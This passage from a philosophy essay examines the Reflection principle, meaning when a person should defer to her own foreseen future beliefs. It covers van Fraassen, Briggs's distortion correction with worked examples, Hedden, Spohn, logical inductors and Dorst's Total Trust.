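Van Fraassen defends Reflection without adding exceptions. He argues that in each supposed counterexample, the person either is irrational or does not really violate the principle. For example, someone who expects to be dead or in a coma next year expects to have no opinions then, so she has no later opinions to match and satisfies the principle trivially.

He then extends this to people who will still be talking. Someone who talks in his sleep, repeats what a torturer dictates or acts on a hypnotist's suggestion is not expressing opinions of his own, however convinced he sounds. On this view, the man who takes LSQ will have no opinion of his own about flying. Reflection applies only to a person's own opinions, so he has no future opinion about flying for his present one to match.

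For everything else van Fraassen relies on what he calls integrity. If a colleague asks the keeper of the department's cookie fund whether he will steal from it, the proper answer is no, and it would be odd for him to estimate the probability from the behaviour of other treasurers. A woman makes the same mistake if she answers a marriage proposal by saying that she fully intends to marry the man and that, according to statistics, 78% of such intentions lead to marriage. Even if he believes her, she has only predicted that they will marry and has not made the commitment he asked for.

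In the main example, a scientist's team discovers that belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical, results from a dietary deficiency. The scientist is not a materialist, but he learns that his diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. It seems he should expect to become a materialist and so, according to Reflection, start moving toward materialism now. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should reply that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind about materialism only for good reasons.

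To show that this is realistic, van Fraassen describes people whose chilblains hurt before it rains. When their condition gets worse, they learn to wait for more pain before predicting rain. They still feel the initial inclination to predict rain, but they don't treat it as their considered opinion. The scientist can treat a growing sympathy for materialism in the same way. If the deficiency also destroys his ability to make this correction, he will no longer be in control of what he thinks, and the point about disability applies. Van Fraassen gives the same answer to the Messiah example. Integrity requires the man to promise only that he won't conclude, on insufficient grounds, that he is the Messiah. If he becomes unable to keep this promise, he is in the same position as someone who has taken the drug.

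The defence has practical value. Someone who foresees a bad change of mind should ask whether she can prevent it before she asks how much to discount it. The scientist, for example, could take a supplement.

It is much weaker, though, as a defence of the unqualified principle. A sincere resolution is only partial evidence that a person will keep it. Suppose a man has resolved three times to check flattering stories about his political party before believing them, and has failed each time. He can sincerely make the resolution again and still think he will probably break it. Van Fraassen can say that the man is able to keep his resolution but chooses not to, which is irrational but forgivable, as cheating a little on one's taxes might be. Or he can say that the man is unable to keep it and so is disabled. Neither answer helps the man decide what to believe in the meantime.

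Briggs makes a similar point against Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who said in 1994 that Reflection describes a mildly idealised person called Rational Joe. Joe makes mistakes, but he corrects the ones he notices, and he does not expect to err more in one direction than the other. Most people know of faults in their thinking that they suspect they can't correct, and if they followed Reflection as Joe does, they would be ignoring those faults.

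Neither half of the defence applies to the forgotten dinner either. The woman's later credence of 0.1 will be her own, and she will have formed it by a method she endorses today, so van Fraassen has to rely on his separate suggestion that she will have no opinion about that particular evening.

### Drink, fatigue and infatuation

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1988 that Reflection should apply only to later opinions that a person reaches through changes she herself considers reasonable. Van Fraassen objects that this revises the principle instead of defending it, and asks whether a revision is needed. He accepts that the answer depends on cases between a coma and a weather forecaster's careful update, such as fear, fatigue, alcohol and infatuation.

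Van Fraassen imagines a long dinner with an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine, a rum tart and a brandy, after which he speaks confidently of his ability to drive home. He finds it hard to say whether this confidence would be an opinion of his, and the question is even harder for the middle of the meal. Maher had described someone who is sure he will be overconfident after ten drinks and regards that overconfidence as truly his own. Van Fraassen calls this an unrealistic cliché, because drink sometimes makes people gloomy or underconfident, and because ten drinks affect people much as the more extreme drugs do. But he admits that a slippery slope leads from here to cases that the disability defence does not clearly cover.

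A man who has drunk two glasses of wine is such a case. He can follow an argument, remember what he thought this morning and defend what he says, so it is implausible that he has no opinions. He might correct for the wine, as the chilblain sufferers correct for their pain. But if he knows before drinking that he never does, he can foresee that he will have a genuine opinion that is mildly and predictably too confident, and he should not adopt it now. To rescue Reflection, van Fraassen would have to call the man's failure to correct for two glasses a disability, and then almost any bias that a person can't overcome would count as one.

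Fatigue is easier to handle when its effects are unpredictable. A teacher who marks essays at midnight may be too harsh or too lenient. If she can't predict which, foreseeing this only widens the range of marks she thinks she might give. Van Fraassen rightly says that this does not conflict with General Reflection. But if she knows she always becomes harsher after eleven, a low mark at midnight partly reflects the late hour.

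Infatuation is a harder case for the disability defence because it can last for months and leave the rest of a person's reasoning intact. A man who expects to fall in love with a colleague might foresee that he will think her unusually honest. He will sincerely believe this, act on it and give reasons for it, some of which may be good, since he will know her much better by then. He may also come to want different things, but that is different from being wrong about her honesty.

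Jeffrey's restriction fits these cases better. Under it, the drinker and the lover can have real opinions without having to adopt them in advance. Its weakness is that it depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable", which the person judges for herself. The small-town scientist could protect his hypothesis by declaring that any loss of faith in it would be unreasonable. Qualified Reflection is a stricter test because he would have to say whether he expects to respond badly to the evidence or expects the evidence itself to be false. Almost nobody can be certain of avoiding both problems, so in practice people usually have to estimate how large a failure to expect.

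### Questions to ask of a foreseen change of mind

Someone who foresees that she will change her mind can ask:

- What will cause the change? If she would be just as likely to end up with the belief whether or not it were true, her ending up there is no evidence for it.
- Will she still have the relevant information that she has now, and will she still be able to tell that it is reliable?
- Will the new things she comes to accept be true, or does she expect someone to deceive her?
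- Could any evidence that she might realistically encounter justify so much confidence? If so, is she more likely to meet that evidence or to fall under some bad influence that would have the same effect?
- Can she predict the direction of her mistakes? If she can't, her forecast should be wider, but she has no reason to shift it one way.
- Would she distrust the same process if she expected it to confirm what she already thinks?
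- Can she prevent the problem, for example by writing down her present reasons or by putting off the decision until she is sober?

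## How to correct a forecast for expected distortion

A person who can't rule out bad reasoning or false evidence has to decide how much weight to give a belief she expects to hold. Under the ordinary rules of probability she has three options, which van Fraassen lists when he discusses forgetting. She can take the later opinion at face value, as Reflection requires. She can treat it as irrelevant, so that supposing she will hold it doesn't change what she thinks now. Or she can give it some weight without necessarily taking it at face value, and choose conditional credences that still average out to her present credence.

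Van Fraassen largely dismisses the third option. He is discussing people who discard memories to save effort, and he suspects that keeping all these numbers consistent would defeat that purpose. But the woman in the insect-farming case isn't trying to save effort, and the third option describes her best. She thinks a year of argument would teach her something, though less than she would believe it had by the end.

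Several philosophers have tried to work out the details of this option. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* revises Reflection to allow for partial deference. Spohn keeps the original principle for changes that improve a person's opinions and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting and other changes for the worse. The woman doesn't know which kind of change she will go through, so she needs a single rule that covers both. Briggs provides one, starting from the case where no correction is needed.

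### When no correction is necessary

Qualified Reflection says that P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r for anyone who is certain of two things:

- **She will update as she now thinks right.** For everything B that she might learn, her later credence in A given B will be the same as her present credence in A given B.
- **What she takes as evidence will be true.** If she becomes certain of B, then B is the case.

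Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her own present credences, that the things she might learn form a partition, and that she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

The proof follows the earlier derivation of Reflection from conditionalization, which needs both conditions. By the second condition, any evidence that moves her credence in A to r is true, so supposing that she ends at r amounts to supposing that one of the pieces of evidence that would take her there is true. By the first, her present credence in A given any one of those pieces is r. Her present credence in A given that she ends at r is an average of these credences, so it is also r.

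The man with the weather table could violate either condition. If he looks through a tinted window, he may become certain that the sky is dark when it is clear, which violates the second condition. He violates the first if a dark sky would lead him to a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.6.

The conditions can also hold for one later credence and not for another. Briggs holds that if a person is certain she would end at a particular credence r only by updating properly on true evidence, she should obey Reflection for that r, even if she distrusts other values. The woman might fully trust her later credence if it is 0.1 but have doubts about it if it is 0.9.

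### Defining the distortion

Where the conditions fail, she has to subtract something from the foreseen credence. Briggs calculates how much by listing the ways W in which she might end at r, each of which combines something she might learn with her ending there. For each way, she takes r and subtracts the credence in A that she now thinks it would merit. She then averages these differences, weighting each by how likely it is given that she ends at r. The result is the expected distortion:

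D_r = Σ [r − P0(A | W)] × P0(W) / P0(P1(A) = r)

D_r is positive if she expects r to be too high and negative if she expects it to be too low. The Distorted Reflection rule is:

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r − D_r

Suppose the tinted window makes the man mistake a clear sky for a dark one a fifth of the time. Clear and dark skies are equally likely, so he has a 0.5 probability of correctly seeing a dark sky and a 0.1 probability of wrongly seeing one. In both cases his credence in rain will end at 0.6. That credence is right if the sky is dark, but 0.4 too high if the sky is clear, because a clear sky justifies only 0.2. D is therefore 0.4 × 0.1/0.6, or about 0.07, and on the supposition that he will end at 0.6, his credence in rain should be about 0.53.

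Anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability already satisfies Distorted Reflection. If she averages the credences in A that each way of ending at r would merit, she gets her present credence in A on the supposition that she ends at r. D_r is r minus that credence, so subtracting D_r from r gives the same credence again. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, calls the result an "obvious theorem". The rule therefore cannot show that coherent credences are wrong, whereas Reflection rules out many sets of credences that are coherent at a single time.

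The correction formula is useful because it makes the estimate explicit. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the rules of probability and is useful because it breaks a difficult calculation into easier parts. Few people could say offhand how much weight to give a future credence of 0.9 about insect farming. They could more easily list what might produce that credence, then estimate how likely each cause is and how much confidence it would justify. Someone who disagrees can then say which of these figures she disputes.

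### The eloquent magician

Maher imagines a magician called Persi who is about to toss a coin. In one version, Persi can make the coin land as he likes and will tell anyone who asks how it will land. In another, he doesn't know but is so eloquent that people believe him anyway. Either conversation would leave a listener certain of the outcome, but she would learn how the coin will land only from the first.

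Maher suggests that regarding a change of mind as learning is the same as satisfying Reflection with respect to it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the change comes from testimony or from a drug. If a drug would make someone certain of heads or of tails, and she thinks a genie will make the coin match whatever she comes to believe, then taking the drug counts as learning the outcome.

Briggs's version falls between Maher's two. The listener is 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin has landed, and she knows that she will believe whatever he says. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. His report therefore justifies a credence of 0.95 in heads, but she will have a credence of 1. D is 0.05, so her credence in heads should be 0.95, supposing that she will become certain of it.

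Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing. There is a 0.45 probability that he will slowly report heads, which merits a credence of 1, and a 0.05 probability that he will quickly report heads, which merits only 0.5. She will be certain of heads in both cases. D is (1 − 0.5) × 0.05/0.5, again 0.05. In the first version she will always be slightly overconfident when he reports heads, while in the second she will usually be right to be certain but occasionally be badly overconfident. Today's correction is the same, but a friend with a stopwatch could warn her in the second version, whereas in the first she could not detect a guess by listening more carefully.

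One can also use the correction to decide whether the conversation is worth having. In one of Maher's examples, a bookie offers a bet that pays a dollar if she calls a coin correctly and costs her two dollars if she does not. Without information about the coin, she would expect to lose 50 cents by betting, so she should decline. A drug that made her certain of one side at random would make her eager to bet without improving her chances. But if she listens to Briggs's Persi and bets on what he tells her, she can expect to gain 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $2, or 85 cents. She can reasonably go to him even though she knows he will leave her overconfident. Briggs agrees that it can make sense to accept some distortion in return for useful testimony, and to doubt one's later self accordingly.

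She would miss this distortion if she looked only at her expected future credence. Persi is as likely to report tails as heads, and if he reports tails, her credence in heads will fall to 0 when it should be 0.05. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5, the same as her present credence, even though she will be overconfident whatever he says. So she has to estimate D separately for each credence she might end up with.

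### A university that changes its students' standards

Persi's listener knows what would make his testimony good or bad. It can be harder to tell whether an influence improves or damages a person's judgment. Briggs describes an applicant to William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who think people may choose what to believe. The applicant is agnostic about God but thinks it 90% likely that studying there would make her a theist. Let us say that her credence in God's existence is now 0.5 and would be 0.9 if she became a theist.

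She might expect the university to ruin her standards. If she would be just as likely to become a theist there whether or not God exists, D is 0.4, the whole difference between her present credence and the later one. Her corrected credence is 0.5, so the forecast does not change her credence, just as the man who expects to take LSQ should not become more confident that he can fly.

She might instead expect a real education. Perhaps she is bad at gathering evidence about God, and the university would make her sensitive to more sentimental evidence. She would then satisfy both conditions of Qualified Reflection, so D would be zero, and her credence in God's existence, supposing that she will become a theist, should be 0.9. Briggs admits that the account does not cover every kind of education. It would not apply if the university gave her good reason to doubt conditionalization itself.

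She might also expect the university to teach her to notice real evidence but overvalue it slightly, which would make her a little too confident, as in the first version of the Persi example. Or she might be unsure whether it will educate or corrupt her, which resembles the version where Persi's speed of talking reveals whether he knows.

Briggs treats all of these as possible ways to understand the example, but I think the applicant's forecast rules some of them out. Enrolling is not evidence that God exists, so supposing that she will enrol should not change her credence in God. If she expects pure education, that credence must be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and she is no longer an agnostic. To stay at 0.5, her credence in God on the supposition that she enrols and becomes a theist can be at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. D is then at least 0.34. If corruption is the only source of distortion,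 she has to attribute at least 86% of her chance of becoming a theist there to corruption. An agnostic who makes this forecast is therefore committed to a very low opinion of the university, even if she has never looked into how it teaches.

### The corrected insect-farming figures

The woman in the insect-farming case is in a similar position. Her credence is 0.30, but she expects it to be either 0.9 (with probability 0.55) or 0.1 (with probability 0.45) at the end of her year.

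Suppose she divides the 0.55 by cause. She thinks there is a 0.15 probability that sound reasoning will take her to 0.9, and a 0.40 probability that she will get there through persuasion that works equally well whether or not the claim is true. She also thinks that she would end at 0.1 only through sound reasoning. If sound reasoning takes her to 0.9, that credence is merited. If persuasion takes her there, she will have learned nothing about insect farming, so the merited credence is still 0.30 and she will be 0.60 too high. Then:

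D = (0.15 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.55 ≈ 0.44

Supposing that she will end at 0.9, her corrected credence is about 0.46. The 0.1 needs no correction, so the total is 0.55 × 0.46 + 0.45 × 0.1, which equals her present credence of 0.30 to two decimal places.

She doesn't have to list every argument she might meet. The sum is the same however she divides the ways of ending at 0.9, provided they don't overlap and she leaves none out. For example, she might think that persuasion will sometimes take her to 0.9 when the arguments she has heard merit 0.9 anyway, and more often when they merit 0.1. If these cases make up 0.10 and 0.30 of the 0.40, the distortion is 0.30 × 0.80/0.55, again about 0.44.

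She could have derived the present credence of 0.30 used in the calculation from the rest of the forecast. Persuasion of this kind is not evidence about insect farming, so she can set aside the 0.40 and look at the remaining 0.60. There she ends at 0.9 with probability 0.15 and at 0.1 with probability 0.45, so her average credence is (0.135 + 0.045)/0.60, or 0.30. The table gives the results for other divisions of the 0.55.

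| Probability of reaching 0.9 through persuasion | Probability of reaching 0.9 through sound reasoning | D at 0.9 | Corrected credence, supposing she ends at 0.9 | Present credence she should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

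If she expects no distortion, her credence should already be 0.54. To justify a credence of 0.30, she has to think that persuasion accounts for nearly three quarters of her chance of reaching 0.9. If she can defend attributing only half of that chance to persuasion, her present credence should be about 0.40.

Every row also assumes that persuasion could only push her toward 0.9. Suppose instead that she distrusts the AI system generally and thinks persuasion would account for the same share of her chance of ending at 0.1 as of her chance of ending at 0.9. Setting aside the persuasion then removes the same proportion of each chance, and the average of what remains is 0.54. She would still have reason to distrust either verdict when she reached it, and her corrected credence would be about 0.64 if she ended at 0.9 and 0.42 if she ended at 0.1. But these average 0.54, so she would have no reason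 to stay at 0.30. A general worry that AI systems are persuasive does not support her present credence unless she also has reason to think that the persuasion would favour one side.

### Errors in an unknown direction

A person may expect to make mistakes without knowing in which direction, like the teacher who marks essays at midnight. Van Fraassen suggests representing this over- or underconfidence by a factor s. Supposing that she will have credence r in A and that her factor is s, her present credence in A is s times r. She can believe that s will be above or below 1 and still satisfy Reflection, as long as she expects it to be 1 on average.

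*Reflections on Reflection* (Green and Hitchcock 1994) describes Rational Joe, who thinks he is as likely to underestimate his evidence as to overestimate it. Suppose he expects to end at 0.7 and thinks his evidence is equally likely to merit 0.5 or 0.9. The two errors cancel, so D is zero. D is also zero for someone who is certain she will end at 0.7 on evidence that merits exactly 0.7. Briggs says that Joe satisfies Reflection by something of a lucky coincidence. He doesn't know which way he will err, which is different from being confident in his judgment.

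Both should have credence 0.7 on the supposition that they will end there, but Joe's later opinion will be less accurate. When his evidence merits 0.5 or 0.9, he will be off by 0.2. Under squared error, his expected penalty is 0.04 larger than if he followed his evidence. D measures only the average error, so a D of zero does not show that a process of reflection is reliable. Joe has no correction to make until he learns which way he errs, but he would gain from learning it.

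Errors also cancel less easily near certainty. Someone who ends at 0.9 can be at most 0.1 too low, but she can be much further too high. If persuasion sometimes leaves the woman 0.60 too high, then for D to be zero, even underestimates of the full 0.1 would have to be six times as likely as those overestimates. At a credence of 1, she cannot be too low at all, so if she expects any error there, D is positive. So if she expects to hold a belief with great confidence, she can't assume that D is zero just because she doesn't know which way she will err.

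### The present self estimates the distortion

The woman makes all these estimates before her year begins, using the opinions that the year might correct. Her present credence is 0.24 below her expected future credence, so she can simply declare that this is the average distortion. This is correct, since a D of 0.44 at 0.9, weighted by its probability of 0.55, comes to 0.24. But she has learned nothing about the AI system or herself, because she has only expressed her disagreement with the forecast as a number.

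Anyone can do the same, however stubborn. Suppose another woman has the same forecast but a present credence of 0.05. She can conclude that the average distortion is 0.49 and that D at 0.9 is at least 0.81. Her credences are coherent, so Distorted Reflection gives her no reason to think she is wrong. The small-town scientist could protect his hypothesis in the same way, by declaring that the evidence he expects to find against it will be misleading. He would be right to set the forecast aside if he had grounds for expecting to be misled. Otherwise he would be using D to excuse his reluctance to give up the hypothesis.

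To guard against this, the woman can first write down how likely persuasion is to move her in each direction, and only then work out what her present credence should be. If the result is 0.45, she has a reason to move from 0.30. She shouldn't raise her estimate of persuasion just to get back to 0.30, but only if she finds something she overlooked about how the year would go.

This will not help if her present standards are wrong, because she calculates D by comparing each foreseen credence with what she now thinks the evidence would merit. Suppose she gives too little weight to the possibility that insects suffer, and a year of reflection would teach her to give it the right weight. By her present standards, the arguments she will have heard merit a credence well below 0.9, so she will count the improvement as distortion. The educational reading of the university example doesn't solve this,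 because on that reading the applicant learns to notice new evidence but already knows how to weigh it.

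## What makes a later judgment better than the present one

Someone whose present standards are wrong will mistake an improvement in her judgment for a distortion. To avoid this, she needs a reason to trust her later judgment that doesn't depend on her already agreeing with it. A later judge may know more, reason better, or have thought longer about the same facts. The woman in the insect-farming case could gain all three advantages in her year. She might read new studies of pain in insects, stop discounting animals that look unlike her, and notice that a principle she already accepts about dogs also applies to crickets.

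### Knowing more and weighing better

In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database-expert deserves deference because she has more information, and an analyst-expert because she is better at judging what a given piece of information supports.

A person can simply adopt the credence of a database-expert who knows everything that she knows. With an analyst-expert who lacks some of her information, she has to be more careful. Suppose a specialist would put the probability of a disease at 0.2 given a patient's symptoms, but at 0.6 if he also knew that her mother had it. The patient knows about her mother and hasn't told him. She should adopt 0.6, which is the specialist's conditional credence given her extra information. If E is that information and S stands for the specialist's credences, the rule is:

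P0(A | E and S(A | E) = r) = r

Elga calls an advisor of this kind a guru and applies the same idea to a person's later self. If a person trusts both her later memory and her later judgment, her credence now should match her later credence. If she trusts only the judgment, she should match the credence she would later have if someone restored the information she had lost. The woman eating spaghetti can trust her later judgment completely in this sense, because she would again be certain of tonight's dinner if someone reminded her of it.

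Analyst expertise also helps someone who doubts her present standards. Suppose the woman in the insect-farming case expects to hear arguments that merit a credence of 0.5 by her present standards but will move her to 0.9. On the arguments alone, the distortion is 0.4. But if she thinks she will be a better judge of such arguments in a year, her being persuaded is further evidence, which might raise the merited credence to 0.8 and cut the distortion to 0.1. She would still fail the first condition of Qualified Reflection, because she doesn't expect to update as she now thinks right, but she would have good reason to move most of the way to 0.9.

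A person who defers to her expected future moral judgment needs grounds for thinking that her judgment will improve, not just change. A chess student can point to the growing number of problems she solves correctly as evidence of improvement. Philosophers dispute whether anything comparable could identify a good judge of moral questions.

### Whether it matters that the later judge is oneself

The specialist and the later self earn deference in the same way. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, concludes that Reflection should give way to a rule about experts in general. By an expert he means someone who, you believe, has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. His rule, Expert Deference, is:

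P0(A | X is an expert with credence r in A) = r

A person's later self is often worth deferring to, which is why Reflection seems attractive. The rule doesn't apply when she expects to be drunk or to have forgotten things, because her later self is then not worth deferring to. A weather forecaster or a past self can also be worth deferring to. For example, someone who believes that ten years ago she thought she was eating cereal should believe that she was.

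Hedden supports this with a puzzle about personal identity. A woman steps into a machine in New York that destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both duplicates, one of them or neither. Suppose someone tells her in advance what each duplicate will believe about quantum mechanics. Hedden thinks she can decide how much weight to give these opinions without deciding whether either duplicate will be her, whereas Reflection applies only if one of them will be.

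If Hedden is right, the woman in the insect-farming case should give the judgment of a stranger who has already spent such a year as much weight as her own later judgment, provided she thinks the stranger is as well informed and reasons as well as her later self. The stranger is also more useful to her, because she can ask for the stranger's conclusion today.

Hedden argues that the rule doesn't give conflicting instructions when there are several experts. If Alice has credence 0.5 in rain and Bob has 0.75, you can't match both, but he thinks you also can't rationally be certain that both are experts while knowing these figures. An expert knows everything you know, so Alice and Bob would each know the other's credence, know that the other knew, and so on. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people in this position must agree if they started from the same credences. Hedden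 thinks experts must have started from the same credences because he accepts Uniqueness, the principle that any total body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational.

This answer doesn't cover someone who only has expectations about what the experts think. For that case, Hedden adapts the proof of Qualified Reflection, putting the expert in place of the later self. He has to assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, that the person is certain what the rational starting credences are, and that she has them herself. Hedden admits that these assumptions are very strong but points out that the matching derivation of Reflection needs equally strong ones.

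The last assumption limits the proof to database-experts. If she already weighs evidence perfectly, nobody can weigh it better, so the proof gives her no reason to defer to an analyst.

Hedden's claim that a person's own later self has no special standing also depends heavily on Uniqueness. If there are several reasonable ways to weigh the same evidence, her later self is more likely than a stranger to weigh it as she does, and so is a better guide to what she would conclude if she knew more. Hedden defends Uniqueness for beliefs but finds it less plausible for preferences, since rationality doesn't require preferring chocolate to vanilla. Someone who thinks moral views partly express preferences therefore has some reason to care whether the later judge is herself.

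### When the earlier judgment is the better one

Hedden's rule lets a person defer to her past self as well as her future one. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, builds this into Reflection itself by adding a backward-looking half:

P1(A | my earlier credences were P0) = P0(A)

The original half still covers changes for the better, and the backward half covers changes for the worse. Both cannot apply to the same change, because the earlier and later selves would each have to adopt the other's credences, which is possible only if nothing has changed. Spohn combines the two halves into a single principle that a person in one state of opinion should defer to the other if she takes the other to be superior.

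The backward half applies where Reflection offers no guidance. If the spaghetti eater forgets tonight's dinner and later finds a diary entry recording her certainty about it, she should become certain again. Spohn sees the same principle behind archives and museums, which people build to protect themselves against forgetting.

Spohn lets the person herself judge which state is superior, to keep the principle separate from arguments about whether gut feelings or epiphanies improve anyone's opinions. But the man who has taken LSQ may well consider his new state superior, and the principle then requires him to ignore what he believed before he took it.

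The principle also treats every change as simply favourable or simply unfavourable. Spohn defends this by saying that people welcome some changes and try to prevent others, with no neutral or incomparable changes in between. The woman's year looks mixed, since she expects both good arguments and some one-sided persuasion. If she classifies the whole year as favourable, she should now have credence 0.54. If she classifies it as unfavourable, she should stay at 0.30 now and return to 0.30 in a year, whatever she has heard. A partial correction fits her expectations better than either. Spohn also leaves open how to apply the principle to a series of changes, which a year of reflection would surely involve.

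He restricts his principle to empirical claims because he thinks knowledge of abstract and formal matters needs different methods. This restriction may well exclude moral reflection.

### Learning by thought alone

The ordinary rules of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth and forbid having less confidence in a claim than in something that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show why this is a problem, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeys the rules must then be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has not calculated the digit.

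The woman will spend most of her year reasoning. Suppose that principles she already accepts and facts she already knows together imply that insect farming is wrong. The rules of probability then require her to be at least as confident in that conclusion today as she is in those principles and facts taken together. Under these rules, she has nothing to learn from working out the implication, though in practice it might take her months.

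Garrabrant and colleagues describe a kind of program, called a logical inductor, that can learn in this way. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. Each probability can be treated as a price. If a sentence has probability 0.5, traders can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The program is a logical inductor if no trader using a strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist.

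To meet this one requirement, the program has to detect patterns before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could trust later ones that he could not prove. If the program kept underpricing sentences from a similarly reliable source, a trader could buy them cheaply and profit when they were proved.

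Two of their theorems resemble forms of Reflection. Let φn be the nth sentence in some list that a computer can generate quickly, Pn the program's probabilities on day n, En its expectations on that day, and f(n) some later day. The theorem of no expected net update is:

Pn(φn) ≈ En(Pf(n)(φn))

The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. So in the long run, the program's present probability for a sentence matches the probability it expects to give that sentence later, as in the expectation form. If it expected its price for a share to rise from 30 cents to 54, traders could profit by buying now and selling later.

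This still leaves room for severe self-distrust. The program could give a sentence probability 0.5 while being sure that it will later compute the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability would be 0.5, as the theorem requires. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Put informally, it is:

Pn(φn | Pf(n)(φn) > p) ≳ p

Conditional on the program later giving a sentence a probability above p, its current probability for that sentence is at least p, again up to a gap that shrinks to zero.

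The informal version fails for a sentence that is true only if the program will later give it a probability below p. If the program will give it more than p, the sentence is false, so its present probability on that supposition should be near 0. The exact theorem avoids the problem by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, so that the program can condition only on an approximate later probability. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) uses a similar sentence to show that even a version of Reflection about one's present credences leads to contradiction when added to a basic theory in which sentences can refer to their own probabilities. Few moral claims refer to anyone's confidence in them, so this exception matters little to the woman.

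The limits on time matter more. Both theorems describe what happens in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that convergence may be very slow and that their program wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about. So the theorems put no bound on how far one person's opinion may drift in a year. But they do show that she can't dismiss her forecast merely because arguments aren't evidence in the usual sense, since reasoners who learn only by thinking can face the same pressure to anticipate their later opinions.

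### Whether the model reaches moral claims

A logical inductor's theorem prover works from axioms that someone has chosen. If those axioms include "causing pain for a trivial benefit is wrong", the inductor will learn to predict what they imply about insects. But people who disagree about insect farming may also disagree about that axiom, and the inductor cannot settle their dispute by assuming it.

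Suppose instead that the axioms neither prove nor refute a moral claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the program's probability for such a claim still settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems about later probabilities also cover undecidable sentences, but they are less reassuring here. A share in a theorem eventually pays a dollar, so a trader who recognises the truth early makes money and moves the price toward a dollar. A share in an undecidable claim never pays out, so traders can profit only from movements in its price or from conflicts between its price and those of related claims. Their trading makes the program's probabilities stable and consistent, but two such programs could settle on different probabilities, with no proof to show which was closer to the truth.

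The comparison with Hardy fails here too. He could trust Ramanujan's later results because he had checked the earlier ones, but the woman has no proved moral claims she can use to check her later self's judgments.

Much of her reflection is nonetheless like mathematics. She can discover that two of her principles conflict, or that one has a consequence she had overlooked. Other parts depend on empirical questions, such as whether crickets feel pain. Logical induction is a reasonable model of how she will learn if she expects to reach 0.9 mainly through discoveries of these kinds, but it gives her little reason to trust the result if she expects to get there by coming to find some new principle compelling.

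### Judges who doubt their own judgment

Careful thought can also leave someone less sure that her own opinions deserve trust. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if she is not certain that her opinions are the expert ones. A later self is modest in this sense if she doesn't know exactly what her own credences are.

Here is one of their examples, applied to a later self. A woman now has credence 0.5 in a claim A. She knows her later credence will be 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her later self will know this too, but won't be able to tell which of the two credences she has. When her credence in A is 0.9, she will give probability 0.1 to that credence being 0.2.

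| | Later credence in A | Present credence in A, supposing that later credence | What Reflection requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A is false | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Today she can reason that if her credence ends at 0.9, A must be true. Her credence in A on that condition is therefore 1, not 0.9, which violates Reflection. She also violates the expectation form, because her expected later credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while her present credence is 0.5. Yet her later self is worth trusting, since her credence will move toward the truth either way. If someone offers her a choice of sides in an even-money bet on A, she expects to gain nothing by choosing now, but her later self will always choose the winning side.

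Some philosophers have responded with a principle called New Reflection, which requires a person to match the credence that the expert would have on learning her own credences. In the example, the later self would become certain of A on learning that her credence was 0.9, so a present conditional credence of 1 is correct.

Dorst and colleagues accept New Reflection but think it too weak. Suppose the later self's credence in A will be 0.2 if A is true and 0.8 if A is false. Her credence always leans the wrong way, but she too would work out whether A is true if she learned her own credence, so the present self satisfies New Reflection. If the present self's credence in A is 0.5, she also satisfies the expectation form, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. So for modest judges, matching one's expected later credence is neither necessary for trust nor enough to justify it.

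They propose instead that to defer to someone is to prefer, for any decision whatever, that she make it using her opinions rather than that you make it using yours. They call this Value. The first later self passes and the second fails. To find what Value requires of credences, they start from a principle that Dorst introduced in *Evidence* (2020):

P0(A | P1(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

A person should be at least 90% confident of a claim on the supposition that the expert is. She may be more confident, so the first later self passes this test.

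Dorst conjectured that a slightly stronger version, which also covers conditional credences, was equivalent to Value. A computer search found a counterexample with three possibilities, to which the person gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays $29 in the first possibility and loses $3 in the second and $13 in the third. She expects to lose 26 cents by taking it, but every opinion that the expert might have favours taking it, although she trusts the expert about every claim. The principle therefore has to cover quantities as well as claims. Total Trust does this, with E0 and E1 for the person's and the expert's expectations:

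E0(X | E1(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for any quantity X

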